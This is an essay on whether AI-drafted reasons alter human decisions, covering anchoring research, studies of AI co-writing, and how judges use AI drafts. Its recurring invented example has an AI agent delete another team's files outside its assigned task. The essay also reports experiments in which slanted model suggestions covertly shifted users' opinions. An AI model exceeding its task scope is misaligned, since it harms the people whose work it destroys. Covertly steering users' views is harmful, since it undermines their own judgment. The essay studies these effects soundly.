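# Does an AI-written first draft change the human decision it is meant to serve?

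## The question, and the argument that delegating a draft is harmless

Some decision-makers have begun to settle a matter themselves, then ask a large language model (an AI system that learns from text and produces text in reply to instructions) to draft the reasons, which they revise and sign. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes a federal judge in Texas, Xavier Rodriguez, who sometimes works this way in areas of law he knows well. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) reports that a court in Shenzhen does so systematically. Courts are the best-documented example, but officials who refuse permits, doctors who turn down referrals and engineers who take AI systems out of service also have to give written reasons.

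Drafting with AI was still rare among US federal judges when researchers last surveyed them. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed judges in December 2025 and got 112 replies. More than 60% had used some AI tool in their work, but only 1.8%, or two judges, used one to draft documents that go into the case file, such as orders and opinions. Fewer than one in four of the judges who received the survey replied, and the figure is now a year old, so it is a better guide to early use than to current use.

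The question is whether the draft changes what the person concludes.

### A suspension

In an invented case, a company assigns an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to clear old test files out of one folder. The agent does so, then deletes files in a neighbouring folder that belongs to another team. A human reviewer reads the activity log, decides to suspend the agent, and types one line explaining why: "Deleted files outside its task." The reviewer then asks a model to write out the reasons.

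The draft arrives in seconds and is competent. It names the folder, sets out the limits of the agent's task and orders the suspension. It also says the deletion caused "limited harm" and sets the suspension at "seven days", neither of which the reviewer had decided. Nobody had asked the other team whether it kept backups, and the reviewer had at most a vague idea that the agent would stay off until someone worked out what had gone wrong. But seven days sounds reasonable, so the reviewer signs, and on the eighth day the agent resumes work with the same permissions.

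The reviewer would probably say the draft did not change the decision, since the plan was to suspend the agent and that happened, but the team that lost its files might disagree.

The question is hard partly because "the decision" can mean three things. It can mean the choice itself, which here is to suspend. It can mean the reasons that actually moved the reviewer, such as the agent leaving its task and perhaps a similar scare last month. Or it can mean the text that states the reasons, which other people will read and act on. A reviewer can have reasons without writing them down, or sign a text full of good reasons they never considered.

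Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, similarly separates the result of an appeal court case and the legal rule it lays down from the opinion that justifies them. A judge can handle each of these alone, take guidance from an AI on it, or delegate it. Re also points out that the gap between reasons and text long predates AI, since law clerks write most judicial opinions in the United States and judges endorse them afterwards. Re calls these opinions "ratified rationalizations".

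The text of a decision matters because the people who carry out the decision rely on it. When an appeal court sends a case back for proceedings "consistent with this opinion", the lower court must read the opinion to find out what to do. Likewise, the engineer who switches the agent back on after its suspension has only the memo to go by, which gives the length as seven days.

### What the reviewer left open

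The provisional decision is the answer the reviewer had reached before any drafting, here "suspend, because it deleted files outside its task". It leaves open points, which are matters the written reasons have to settle, such as an amount, a duration, the scope of an order or a finding of fact. "Seven days" settles an open point about duration, and "limited harm" settles one about fact.

Whenever one person decides and another writes, some points are left undecided. Courts faced this problem decades ago, in cases where the judge announced a winner and had the winner's lawyer write the findings. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on copied judgments, includes a Maine case from 1983, *Clifford v. Klein*. The trial judge had told the winning lawyer the result but not the reasons for it. The evidence was long and partly conflicting, so the lawyer had to choose which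 testimony to accept. The appeal court thought it highly unlikely that the lawyer's reading of the testimony matched the judge's. It threw out the judgment and sent the case back for proper findings.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion on more favorable facts. The trial judge had issued a memorandum stating the essential findings, asked the winning side to expand on them, let the losing side object, and then issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's version. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that these were the judge's own conclusions. The two trial judges differed in how much they had settled before someone else started writing, and in how much they reworked the draft. By that standard, the reviewer with one line of grounds is much more like the judge in Maine than the judge in *Anderson*.

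How a model treats open points depends partly on its instructions. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, has published a guide for judges who draft with AI. One of its sample prompts (Schlegel, 2025, in *AI in Chambers*) has the model look for issues that the opinion has missed, "list them and then ask me how to address each one", so the judge decides how to resolve them. Another, "This is too conclusory, expand factual basis for clarity", lets the model choose the facts. The guide requires a human to confirm afterwards that the record supports every factual assertion. This protects against invented facts, but less against the model's choice of facts, because the record may support a fact that the judge never relied on.

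### Four ways of working

Whether a draft can fill an open point unnoticed depends on who writes, and on what the person has settled by then.

| Way of working | When the person settles the outcome | Who writes the first full text | The suspension case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | Before or during the writing | The person | The reviewer types "suspended for" and has to think of a number |
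| Co-writing | Before or during the writing | The person, with words or sentences that a model suggests | The reviewer types "suspended for" and the model offers "seven days" |
| Draft-first | After seeing the draft | The model | The reviewer opens the file and finds a memo that already proposes suspension |
| Decide-first | Before asking for the draft | The model | The reviewer records "suspend", and the memo comes back with "seven days" in it |

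Real workflows don't fit the table neatly. Schlegel's guide nominally describes a decide-first workflow, in which the judge reads the briefs without AI and asks for a draft opinion only "once a position is set". Between those steps, however, the judge has the model write a neutral summary of the case and then give the strongest argument for each side. AI text may therefore have helped form the judge's position, even if that position is firm by the time drafting starts.

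Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida whom Wu interviewed, describes something in between. He does not let the AI decide how he rules, but he likes having a draft to which he can add relevant facts, more case law and the findings he wants to make. He decides the outcome before getting the draft and makes at least some of the findings afterward. Similarly, someone can decide whether to suspend before getting a draft, then use the draft to decide how long the suspension should last.

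### The delegation argument

The case for not worrying about any of this goes roughly as follows.

1. The decision is complete before drafting starts.
2. The draft only expresses it.
3. The person will notice and correct any departure.
4. Writing the reasons oneself would not have changed the decision.

So the draft cannot change the decision.

The four-step argument is a reconstruction, but people who defend AI drafting do make its individual claims. Schlegel writes in *The Order of Work*, a later article on how courts should organise these tools, that drafting tools "help express what the judge has already decided", which is very nearly the first two premises. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge whom Re quotes, put a paragraph from ChatGPT into a judgment in 2023. He explained that he could vouch for it because "I was about to write a paragraph that said that". The third premise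 is the main defence in McCormack's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026). McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, compares the AI to the clerks and staff attorneys who have drafted for American judges for over a century. Judges review, revise and sign the drafts, and "the judge remains the decision-maker".

The argument is decent, and probably right for some decisions. Birss was dealing with a summary of law he already knew, so there was little left to settle. If the draft adds something the person never decided, premise 2 is false, but the argument can still hold if the person checks carefully enough to catch the addition. This is why defenders of AI drafting talk so much about human review.

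Premise 4 is included because whether a draft changed the decision depends on the baseline. A draft that perfectly matches the person's provisional decision changes nothing relative to that decision. But the person might have decided very differently after an hour of writing alone, if the writing had exposed a flaw in the case for suspension. The draft would then have changed the decision by replacing the work that would have exposed the flaw, and inspecting the draft would not reveal this effect.

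The suspension case is the hardest one for premise 3, which was written with errors in mind and does little on a matter where the reviewer had no view. The reviewer would notice "The agent should keep running" because it contradicts what they think, but "seven days" contradicts nothing if they had no number in mind. They could read the memo with full attention, compare every sentence with their own view, find no conflict and sign.

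### What would refute it

One case is enough to disprove the literal claim that a draft "cannot" change a decision. A more useful version is that drafts rarely change decisions in ways that matter, and testing that requires measuring how often they do.

Researchers could check whether the decision was complete by having people record it in full before any drafting, then comparing that record with the text they sign. If the signed texts regularly include durations, amounts or facts that are missing from the records, the decision was not complete. Researchers could also ask people, just before the draft arrives, how long the suspension should last, since anyone who has to stop and think had not decided.

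The cleanest way to test the claim that a draft only expresses the decision is to give a model a fixed decision with fixed grounds, with no human involved, and compare its draft with what it was given. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) comes close to this. It gave models essays that people had written in 2021, along with expert feedback, and asked them to correct only the grammar. The models still changed the text enough to alter its meaning significantly. A change in an essay's meaning is some way from a different verdict in a ruling, but correcting grammar should also leave a model much less room to change the meaning than expanding one line into a page of reasons.

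To test whether people notice departures, researchers can plant some in drafts and count how many remain in the signed version. Something similar has happened by accident in real courts. In 2025, Wu reports, two federal judges issued documents containing nonexistent cases and invented quotations, which they blamed on a clerk and an intern who had used AI. The lawyers in the cases, not the judges, noticed the errors. Two incidents aren't enough to estimate how often judges miss such errors, and these judges may have read the documents less closely than usual. Still, a nonexistent case is about the easiest kind of error to catch, since anyone can look it up, which isn't possible when the question is whether a judge meant "limited harm".

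The remaining claim is that writing the reasons oneself would have made no difference. An experiment could test this by giving people the same cases, randomly assigning them to write their own reasons or receive a draft, and comparing how often each group's members change their minds or end up right. Some law already assumes that writing helps. In *Cormier v. Carty* (1980), another of the rulings that LLRX collects, Massachusetts's highest court held that requiring judges to make findings improves the decision itself, because it forces them to articulate their reasoning as they decide. Re expects AI to weaken this check, since a model can produce a plausible opinion for nearly any view, including a poor one. Both the court and Re offer informed opinions about how judges think, but no data.

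### Five things a draft could change

A study that finds no effect on one of these may have missed an effect on another.

The most obvious thing a draft can change is the outcome, as when a reviewer who meant to suspend the agent reads the draft and issues a warning instead. The usual measure is the reversal rate, the share of cases in which the final decision differs from the provisional one. It would miss the change in the suspension case, because the agent was still suspended. Only the open points changed, so detecting the change requires checking the duration and the finding about harm separately.

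The stated reasons can change while everything else stays the same. For example, the memo might add that the agent "disregarded a clear instruction" when the reviewer thought only that it had strayed. In *Anderson*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the danger that lawyers will exaggerate when they write findings already knowing that the judge has ruled for them. A model has no client and earns no fee, but it is also given the conclusion that the reasons are supposed to support.

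A draft can also change the person's confidence. The reviewer was fairly sure about suspending the agent and, after reading a page of orderly reasons for it, is very sure. This is reinforcement, a rise in confidence that comes from reading a case for one's own view, whether or not the view is right. The signed text doesn't show this change, but it could matter a week later if the agent's developer appeals and the reviewer has to decide how seriously to take the appeal.

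Finally, the draft can affect the reviewer's later views. If another agent deletes the wrong files next month, "seven days" is now the standard response, and the reviewer may even remember having worked out that figure themselves.

None of these changes is bad in itself. Suppose the model, while assembling the facts, finds a message from the other team asking for its folder to be cleared as well, and the reviewer withdraws the suspension. The draft has changed the outcome for the better. Re thinks AI could improve judges' deliberation in this way if they ask it for the best opposing arguments before making up their minds, and could damage it if they decide in a hurry and use the AI to carry out the decision. So researchers can't tell from a high reversal rate whether a workflow is doing harm. They need cases where they know the right answer independently of what the reviewer first thought.

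A correct draft isn't enough either, because someone has to answer for the decision. In 2013, the Supreme Court of Canada considered a case in which a trial judge had copied large parts of one side's submissions into the judgment. According to *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), the copying alone was not enough to undo the decision, but the decision would be undone if a reasonable person would conclude from the text that the judge had not put her mind to the issues and decided them independently. The same test works well for the suspension. A reviewer who signs without stopping at "seven days" has not decided the duration, even if it is right, whereas one who asks how long the investigation will take and then keeps the number has decided it, with some help.

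## Anchoring: how a first figure or answer affects later judgments

People who see a number just before making a numerical judgment tend to give an answer closer to it than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the number an anchor. If "seven days" works as an anchor, the reviewer in the suspension case accepted a week partly because the draft proposed it, and might have accepted a longer suspension if the draft had proposed a month.

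Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006), a review of anchoring research in the courtroom, describes the best-known demonstration, from 1974. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Offering people money for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

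The anchoring index expresses the size of the effect as a fraction. It is the difference between the two groups' estimates, divided by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means their estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. If the same index held for suspensions, reviewers whose drafts proposed thirty days would suspend agents for about eight days longer than reviewers whose drafts proposed seven.

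The index describes a group, so it can hide large differences between people. An average shift of a third could mean that everyone moved a third of the way, or that a third of them adopted the number and the rest ignored it. *Combined anchoring* (2021) suggests that the second pattern is possible. In its experiment, 475 German law students saw sentencing recommendations from both the prosecution and the defence. Both recommendations affected the sentences, and the data best fit the explanation that each one affected different students.

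### Two explanations, and what they predict about a draft

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor and move away from it until they reach a number they can accept, so they tend to stop too early. A reviewer who sees "thirty days" might think that is too long, come down to twenty and stop there, although fourteen would have seemed just as reasonable. Englich points out that this does not easily explain the effect of plausible anchors, such as "seven days", because people who find a number acceptable have no reason to move away from it.

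The main rival explanation is selective accessibility. To decide whether the anchor could be right, people think of facts that would make it right, and those facts are still on their minds when they choose their own number. A judge considering a five-year sentence for rape remembers that the defendant used force. A reviewer considering seven days might remember that the deleted files were old, while one considering thirty days might remember a similar scare last month.

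The two explanations lead to different predictions about a draft that contains arguments as well as a number. If the problem is insufficient adjustment, the arguments matter only because they make the number seem acceptable sooner, and a reviewer who spends more time and effort should move further from it. If the problem is selective recall, the arguments should strengthen the number's effect by supplying facts that fit it. For example, a paragraph on why the harm was limited supplies facts that fit a short suspension. Those facts should also affect other judgments that depend on them, such as whether to restrict the agent's permissions. Extra time would help only if the reviewer spent it looking for facts that support a longer suspension.

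Neither explanation has strong support. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested the prediction that people with less time to adjust will stay closer to the anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants and recommend discarding the current version of the model.

An experiment that Englich describes gives some direct support for selective recall. Legal professionals threw dice to set a prosecutor's sentencing demand, then sorted words on a screen into incriminating and exculpatory. They recognised the incriminating words much faster after a high demand than after a low one, which suggests that the high demand had brought the case against the defendant to mind. However, Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues that reports failures to replicate a key result of the theory.

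A third explanation predicts less harm from a draft. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, describe experiments by Frederick and Mochon in which people guessed the weight of a giraffe. Those who had just guessed the weight of a raccoon gave lower answers, but their guesses of the giraffe's height and of how many grand pianos it would take to balance one didn't change. The anchor seems to have changed how many pounds they considered a lot, not how big they thought a giraffe was. By analogy, reading "seven days" in a draft could lead a reviewer to choose a shorter suspension without thinking the deletion was less serious.

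One experiment suggests that good arguments may not protect people from the influence of a bad number. Englich and Rost gave participants a shoplifting case in which the prosecutor demanded a high or low sentence and the defence made either its three strongest or its three weakest arguments. The prosecutor's demand affected the sentences participants chose, but the quality of the defence's arguments did not, even though participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones. However, Englich and Rost varied the arguments against the prosecutor's number, whereas an AI draft contains arguments for its own.

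### Judges and lawyers

Judges might resist anchors better than students guessing about the United Nations, because they have training, experience and rules about what they may consider. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this in experiments in Germany, using numbers that had no legal meaning (*Playing dice with criminal sentences*, 2006).

In one of these, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was randomly generated. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then set a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand gave higher sentences.

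Because participants might not have believed that the number was random, the researchers ran another version in which participants threw the dice themselves. The dice were loaded to produce a three or a nine. Sentences averaged five months after a three and eight months after a nine, according to a passage by Kahneman that the site Quotewise reproduces, although 79% of participants said afterwards that the number had been irrelevant to their decision. The averages give an anchoring index of 3/6, or 0.5.

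Englich, who ran the study in which people threw dice before passing sentence, says they were junior lawyers with some early courtroom experience. Kahneman wrongly describes them as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench. The experienced judges and prosecutors were in the version where the researchers supplied the number. Both groups followed the anchor, so the error doesn't change the conclusion much.

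The same group also tested more realistic anchors. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) reports that judges gave sentences almost eight months longer when the sentencing demand was 34 months rather than 12, even though they knew a computer science student had made the demand. The index is again about 0.36.

In the United States, Rachlinski and colleagues have spent years giving hypothetical cases to judges at conferences. They usually give every judge the same facts and add a number for half of the judges. The table shows five of these comparisons. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues calculated these values in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021).

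| Number that half the judges saw | Judges | Effect on their decisions | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motion to dismiss because the claim was worth less than $75,000, which almost all of them rejected | 116 | Average award of $882,000, against $1,249,000 without it | 0.42 |
| A settlement demand of $175,000, which the rules told them to ignore | 100 | Lower awards | 0.58 |
| A settlement demand of $10 million, which the rules told them to ignore | 75 | Higher awards | 0.86 |
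| The original 21% interest rate on a loan, which the Supreme Court had called irrelevant | 103 | Higher new interest rates | 0.37 |
| An award of $415,300 that the plaintiff had seen on a television show | 82 | Median award of $50,000, against $6,250 without it | 0.69 |

The result in the first row is the most worrying for people who review AI drafts. The judges considered the low number, correctly rejected it, and then awarded about 30% less than judges who had never seen it. So a reviewer who strikes out "seven days" and writes in a different number may still be influenced by the original figure. In the television case, asking judges to explain their awards didn't reduce the effect.

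The unit in which people are asked to answer can also affect their judgment. Rachlinski and colleagues asked judges to sentence a man for voluntary manslaughter. The 71 judges whose answer blank was marked "years" gave an average sentence of 9.7 years, while the 60 whose blank was marked "months" gave an average of 5.5 years. The researchers suspect that judges get used to the unit they normally work in, so this may be mostly a problem for unfamiliar decisions. Suspending AI agents is an unfamiliar decision for nearly everyone, and a draft that says "seven days" supplies a unit as well as a number.

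Having someone argue the other side doesn't reliably remove an anchor's effect. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked defence lawyers to recommend a sentence after a prosecutor had demanded either 12 or 34 months. The lawyers recommended longer sentences after the higher demand, though none of them reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. The researchers then showed these recommendations to judges and found that most of the prosecutor's influence on the judges came through the defence's recommendations. Similarly, a developer appealing against a 30-day suspension may ask for 20 days when they would otherwise have asked for 5.

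Experience didn't reduce anchoring in the German studies. Experts in criminal law were more confident in their sentences, but their confidence was unrelated to how far the anchor had moved them, so asking reviewers how sure they are of a number won't reveal who has been anchored.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. They found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.58 when they compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and 0.91 when they compared a high anchor with a low one. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the averages to 0.40 and 0.62, which are still substantial. The effects were slightly smaller for legal professionals than for laypeople, but the difference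 was not statistically significant.

Moderate anchors had the largest effects, and extremely high ones had smaller effects. This difference wasn't reliable either, but it makes sense that people would discount an absurd number. A language model asked to draft an order is unlikely to propose an absurdly long suspension, so its figures will usually fall in the range that people have least reason to discount.

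Outside law, the basic effect replicates well. In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated classic anchoring questions about facts with 36 samples of participants and found larger effects than the original research had. The most comprehensive review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 measured effects. Their average is large, about 0.83 on a scale similar to *d*, and remains large after corrections for publication bias.

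Evidence for some versions of the effect is weaker. Rachlinski and colleagues reused the television award in a later experiment with roughly 150 judges in each comparison. For that experiment, Bystranowski and colleagues calculate effects of only 0.33 for a low award and 0.14 for a high one, the second too small to distinguish from zero. Findings also conflict on whether the order in which people see two anchors matters. Englich and Rost found that a prosecutor's demand lost its effect when the defence's demand came first, but order made no difference in the larger *Combined anchoring* experiment. This question bears on whether a reviewer's own earlier answer protects them from the influence of the draft's.

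Knowledge and deliberate attempts to correct the bias both seem to reduce anchoring. *50 Years of Anchoring*, the preprint of the large review, includes a new experiment with 1,968 people in which both changed the size of the effect, while paying people for accuracy did not. This is mildly encouraging for expert reviewers, though the German judges' extensive knowledge helped them little.

All of these anchors came from wheels, dice, lawyers and experimenters. Applying the results to a language model's numbers requires extrapolation, and how much depends on whether people treat those numbers more like a die roll or more like a colleague's estimate.

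### When a number is information

One objection is that people should pay attention to a number from a competent source. If an experienced colleague suggests seven days, a reviewer who moves towards seven is learning something. Englich discusses a version of this as a possible explanation of anchoring, in which people assume that nobody would mention a number unless the right answer was near it.

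Rachlinski and colleagues concede that the objection applies to most of their own earlier studies. A motion to dismiss might show that the defendant honestly thought the case was worth little. A settlement demand is evidence of what a claim is worth, even if the law forbids judges to use it. The high interest rate could have meant that the borrower was a bad risk, and the television award could have meant that the case was more serious than it looked.

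A random anchor, such as a number from a wheel or a die, contains no information about the case, so people who move towards it can't be learning from it. The German experiments therefore show that at least some of the effect on lawyers is a mistake. The experiment with the computer science student shows that a number from someone with no legal expertise can still influence judges' decisions.

But this shows only that the mistake exists, not how large it is in ordinary cases. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Anchoring effect* mentions studies with plainly random procedures, including a die roll, that found no anchoring. Rachlinski and colleagues also wonder whether judges took the dice experiment seriously, since its point must have been hard to see. Still, in the legal studies that Bystranowski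 and colleagues combined, irrelevant anchors had clear effects, with a *d* of 0.52 compared with no anchor. So random numbers probably influence lawyers, but a good part of the influence of a prosecutor's number, or an AI's, may come from reasonable trust in the source.

How much trust is reasonable depends on how accurate the source is. Suppose the reviewer has a number in mind, the draft has another, and the errors in the two are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. If the reviewer's typical error is *r* and the model's is *m*, the best weight to put on the model's number is

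*r*² / (*r*² + *m*²)

If the model and the reviewer are equally accurate, the reviewer should move halfway to the model's number. If the model's errors are typically twice as large, the reviewer should give its number a weight of one fifth. A random number should get no weight. Anchoring is harmful to the extent that people give a number more weight than its accuracy justifies, so an anchoring index should be judged against these weights. An index of 0.36 is far too high for a number from a wheel of fortune, about right for a model whose errors are a third larger than the reviewer's, and too low for a model that is better than the reviewer at this kind of judgment.

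The formula works poorly for open points. Under it, a reviewer with no idea how long a suspension should last has a very large *r* and so should lean heavily on the draft. That is good advice if the model has some basis for its number, but in the suspension case it probably had none. The right length depended on how long the investigation would take, which neither the agent's activity log nor the reviewer's one line of reasons would show. One way to check is to vary the length of the investigation. If the model proposes seven days whether the investigation needs two days or three weeks, its number may sound sensible but is no more informative about duration than the dice were about shoplifting.

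### From numbers to outcomes and reasons

The research applies most directly to numbers in a draft, such as days of suspension, damages or risk scores. The legal studies measured criminal sentences and damages, and an AI draft shows the person a number at the same point as in those studies, just before they commit to their own.

The effect of anchoring on a yes-or-no outcome is less clear. Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring vanished in two studies that departed from the usual method, one of which made people choose between two options instead of giving a number. This suggests that a proposed number may have little effect on a choice between suspending and not suspending. The evidence is weak, because the studies used quick estimation tasks designed to test the effect of time pressure, while a reviewer deciding about an agent is weighing reasons.

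A number in the draft can still affect a yes-or-no decision indirectly. Suppose a company suspends any agent whose risk score is above 70. A reviewer working alone would have given one agent 66, but the draft proposes 80. If the reviewer gives the draft's number a weight of 0.36, the final score is 0.64 × 66 + 0.36 × 80, or about 71, and the agent is suspended. Some evidence suggests that numbers also affect judgments of fact. Englich cites studies of mock juries in which a larger demand for damages raised both the award and the judged probability that the defendant had caused the injury. But Bystranowski and colleagues note that one of these studies found no change in how badly people thought the plaintiff had suffered.

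Anchoring research offers the least evidence on how written reasoning affects judgment. Bystranowski and colleagues included only studies that varied a number and measured a number, and they excluded two because the researchers had varied an entire expert opinion. A drafted memo is much more like an expert opinion than a dice throw. It contains a selection of facts, an argument and often a number, any of which could have led a reader to agree with it. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the number and the reasoning one at a time, keeping the other the same.

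## Writing with AI suggestions: effects on what people say and believe

In co-writing experiments, researchers vary the claims and arguments in a model's suggestions and measure whether people's essays and opinions move towards them. Anchoring experiments usually change only a number and keep the surrounding words the same.

Most of this work builds on one experiment. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. Another 508 had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model, with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good. The remaining 491 had the same assistant, but its hidden instruction was to explain why social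 media is bad. About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, a suggestion began to appear letter by letter. Participants could accept it word by word, ask for a different one or keep typing.

The suggestions changed the essays. Independent raters labelled each sentence. The odds that a sentence argued in favour of social media were about twice as high (2.04 times) with the optimistic assistant as with no assistant. The pessimistic assistant doubled the odds that a sentence argued against it.

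Haste explains some of this, as the essays of people who finished in under 160 seconds moved the most. But the essays of people who spent four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences, still moved towards the assistant's side by a *d* of 0.34. Participants also did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

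The more important result came from a survey after the writing task, in which 35% of the control group and 45% of those who had used the optimistic assistant said that social media was good for society. The optimistic assistant shifted opinions by a *d* of 0.22 and the pessimistic one by 0.19. These effects are small, about half the average anchoring effect in legal studies after correction for publication bias. But they came from a task of about six minutes with a model that is primitive by today's standards, and even a small effect can determine the outcome of a close case.

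Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, much the same team, later ran two more experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the pro-testing position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

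In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, then randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who received them moved from their earlier answers towards the position in the suggestions, and the control group did not. Jakesch and colleagues had picked social media because few people have entrenched views on it, so it matters that the effect also appeared on subjects like the death penalty.

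Roughly 30% of the people offered suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted as well. Because this group was self-selected, it may differ from those who accepted some suggestions. But it probably included many people who disagreed with the model, since participants in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant opposed their views. Self-selection should therefore have left the group further from the model's position than average, rather than closer to it.

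### Noticing the slant, and being warned about it

People in these experiments mostly didn't notice that the text had a slant, but the delegation argument relies on people noticing when a text departs from what they think.

Raters who checked the assistant's full-sentence suggestions for Jakesch and colleagues found that 86% of them supported the intended side. Yet only 10% of participants whose own view matched the assistant's denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. About a third of the participants who agreed with the assistant thought it had influenced their argument, as did about a fifth of those it contradicted. The later experiments gave similar results. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of people who received slanted suggestions called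 them reasonable and balanced.

The question combines two things, so someone who saw that every suggestion took the same side, but found each of them sensible, might well have agreed. These figures therefore probably overstate how many people missed the slant.

The difference between 10% and 30% is still a problem for workflows in which the reviewer decides before the AI writes a draft. A reviewer who asks for reasons to suspend an agent gets a text that supports their view on the main point, and people were least likely to notice that a text was one-sided when it supported their view.

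Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some people before the task that the assistant was biased and told others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

The experiment divided its participants between several topics and conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit from the warnings. But a general warning may do little because people learn that some of the text is slanted, not which of their ideas came from it. On this evidence, a note at the top of a memo that AI drafts may contain bias is a weak safeguard. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better beside each suggestion.

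### How suggestions get into the writing

To find out what happens while people write, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) gave 19 people the social media task with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them right away. The interviewer replayed each session on screen, paused when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the participant had been thinking.

Bhat and colleagues call what they found "reactive writing" and describe it in three stages. In the first, attention capture, a suggestion appears during a pause, when the writer would otherwise have been working out what to say next. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."

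The next step is agreement-governed inclusion, in which writers decide whether to keep a suggestion based on whether they agree with it. The standard is often low. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Good prose also encouraged participants to accept suggestions, and some took it as a sign of expertise. After the first four sentences, one of these participants stopped reading suggestions to the end.

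In the last stage, post-hoc personalisation, writers shorten the text, reword it and add examples from their lives, usually without changing the main idea. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal to it, so the suggestion still determined their subject. Three participants disliked the assistant throughout, including a trained writer who tried to type fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

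Participants could delete anything, so they generally felt in control. But being able to reject an idea doesn't help people consider ideas that never come up. The reviewer in the suspension case could have deleted "limited harm" at any time, but nothing in the draft gave them the reason they needed to ask the other team about backups.

Interviews are a limited way to study an influence that people tend not to notice. Bhat and colleagues therefore also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without AI, which can be used to check whether the pattern from the interviews holds in a larger group. The logs aren't independent evidence that suggestions change opinions, because they come from the 2023 experiment.

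The researchers used a model to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness, addiction and global connectivity. If a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay covered it were 3.97 times as high. When the researchers counted only words that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If 10% of essays would have covered loneliness without a suggestion about it, multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that share to about 31%, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 15%.

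These figures probably overstate the influence of the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever the participant had written. Someone already writing about loneliness would tend to see suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the positive one wrote more about connections with friends and the wider world.

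According to the logs, participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Bhat and colleagues estimate that participants spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions, so the assistant replaced some of the work of composing with judging. A finished draft leaves the person nothing to compose. That matters only if composing would have led them to think of something that judging doesn't.

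### Why suggestions might change opinions

Suggestions may influence people by giving them new information. Someone who had never thought about social media and loneliness might read a sentence about it and find it convincing. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, partly because the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and they would expect persuasion by argument to build gradually. That isn't a strong objection, because a single good argument can persuade someone immediately.

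The list of arguments in the standardised testing experiment is better evidence. People who saw the model's arguments as a list, without the suggestions, were influenced less. But they may have skimmed the list, whereas the suggestions appeared in the line people were typing, so the difference could come from attention rather than from anything special about writing.

Another possibility is that suggestions make one side's arguments easier to recall. A person who has just spent five minutes with the case against social media would think of that case first when answering a survey on the topic. This resembles the selective-recall explanation of anchoring. It could also explain why some people's opinions shifted even though they accepted none of the suggestions, since reading them would have been enough.

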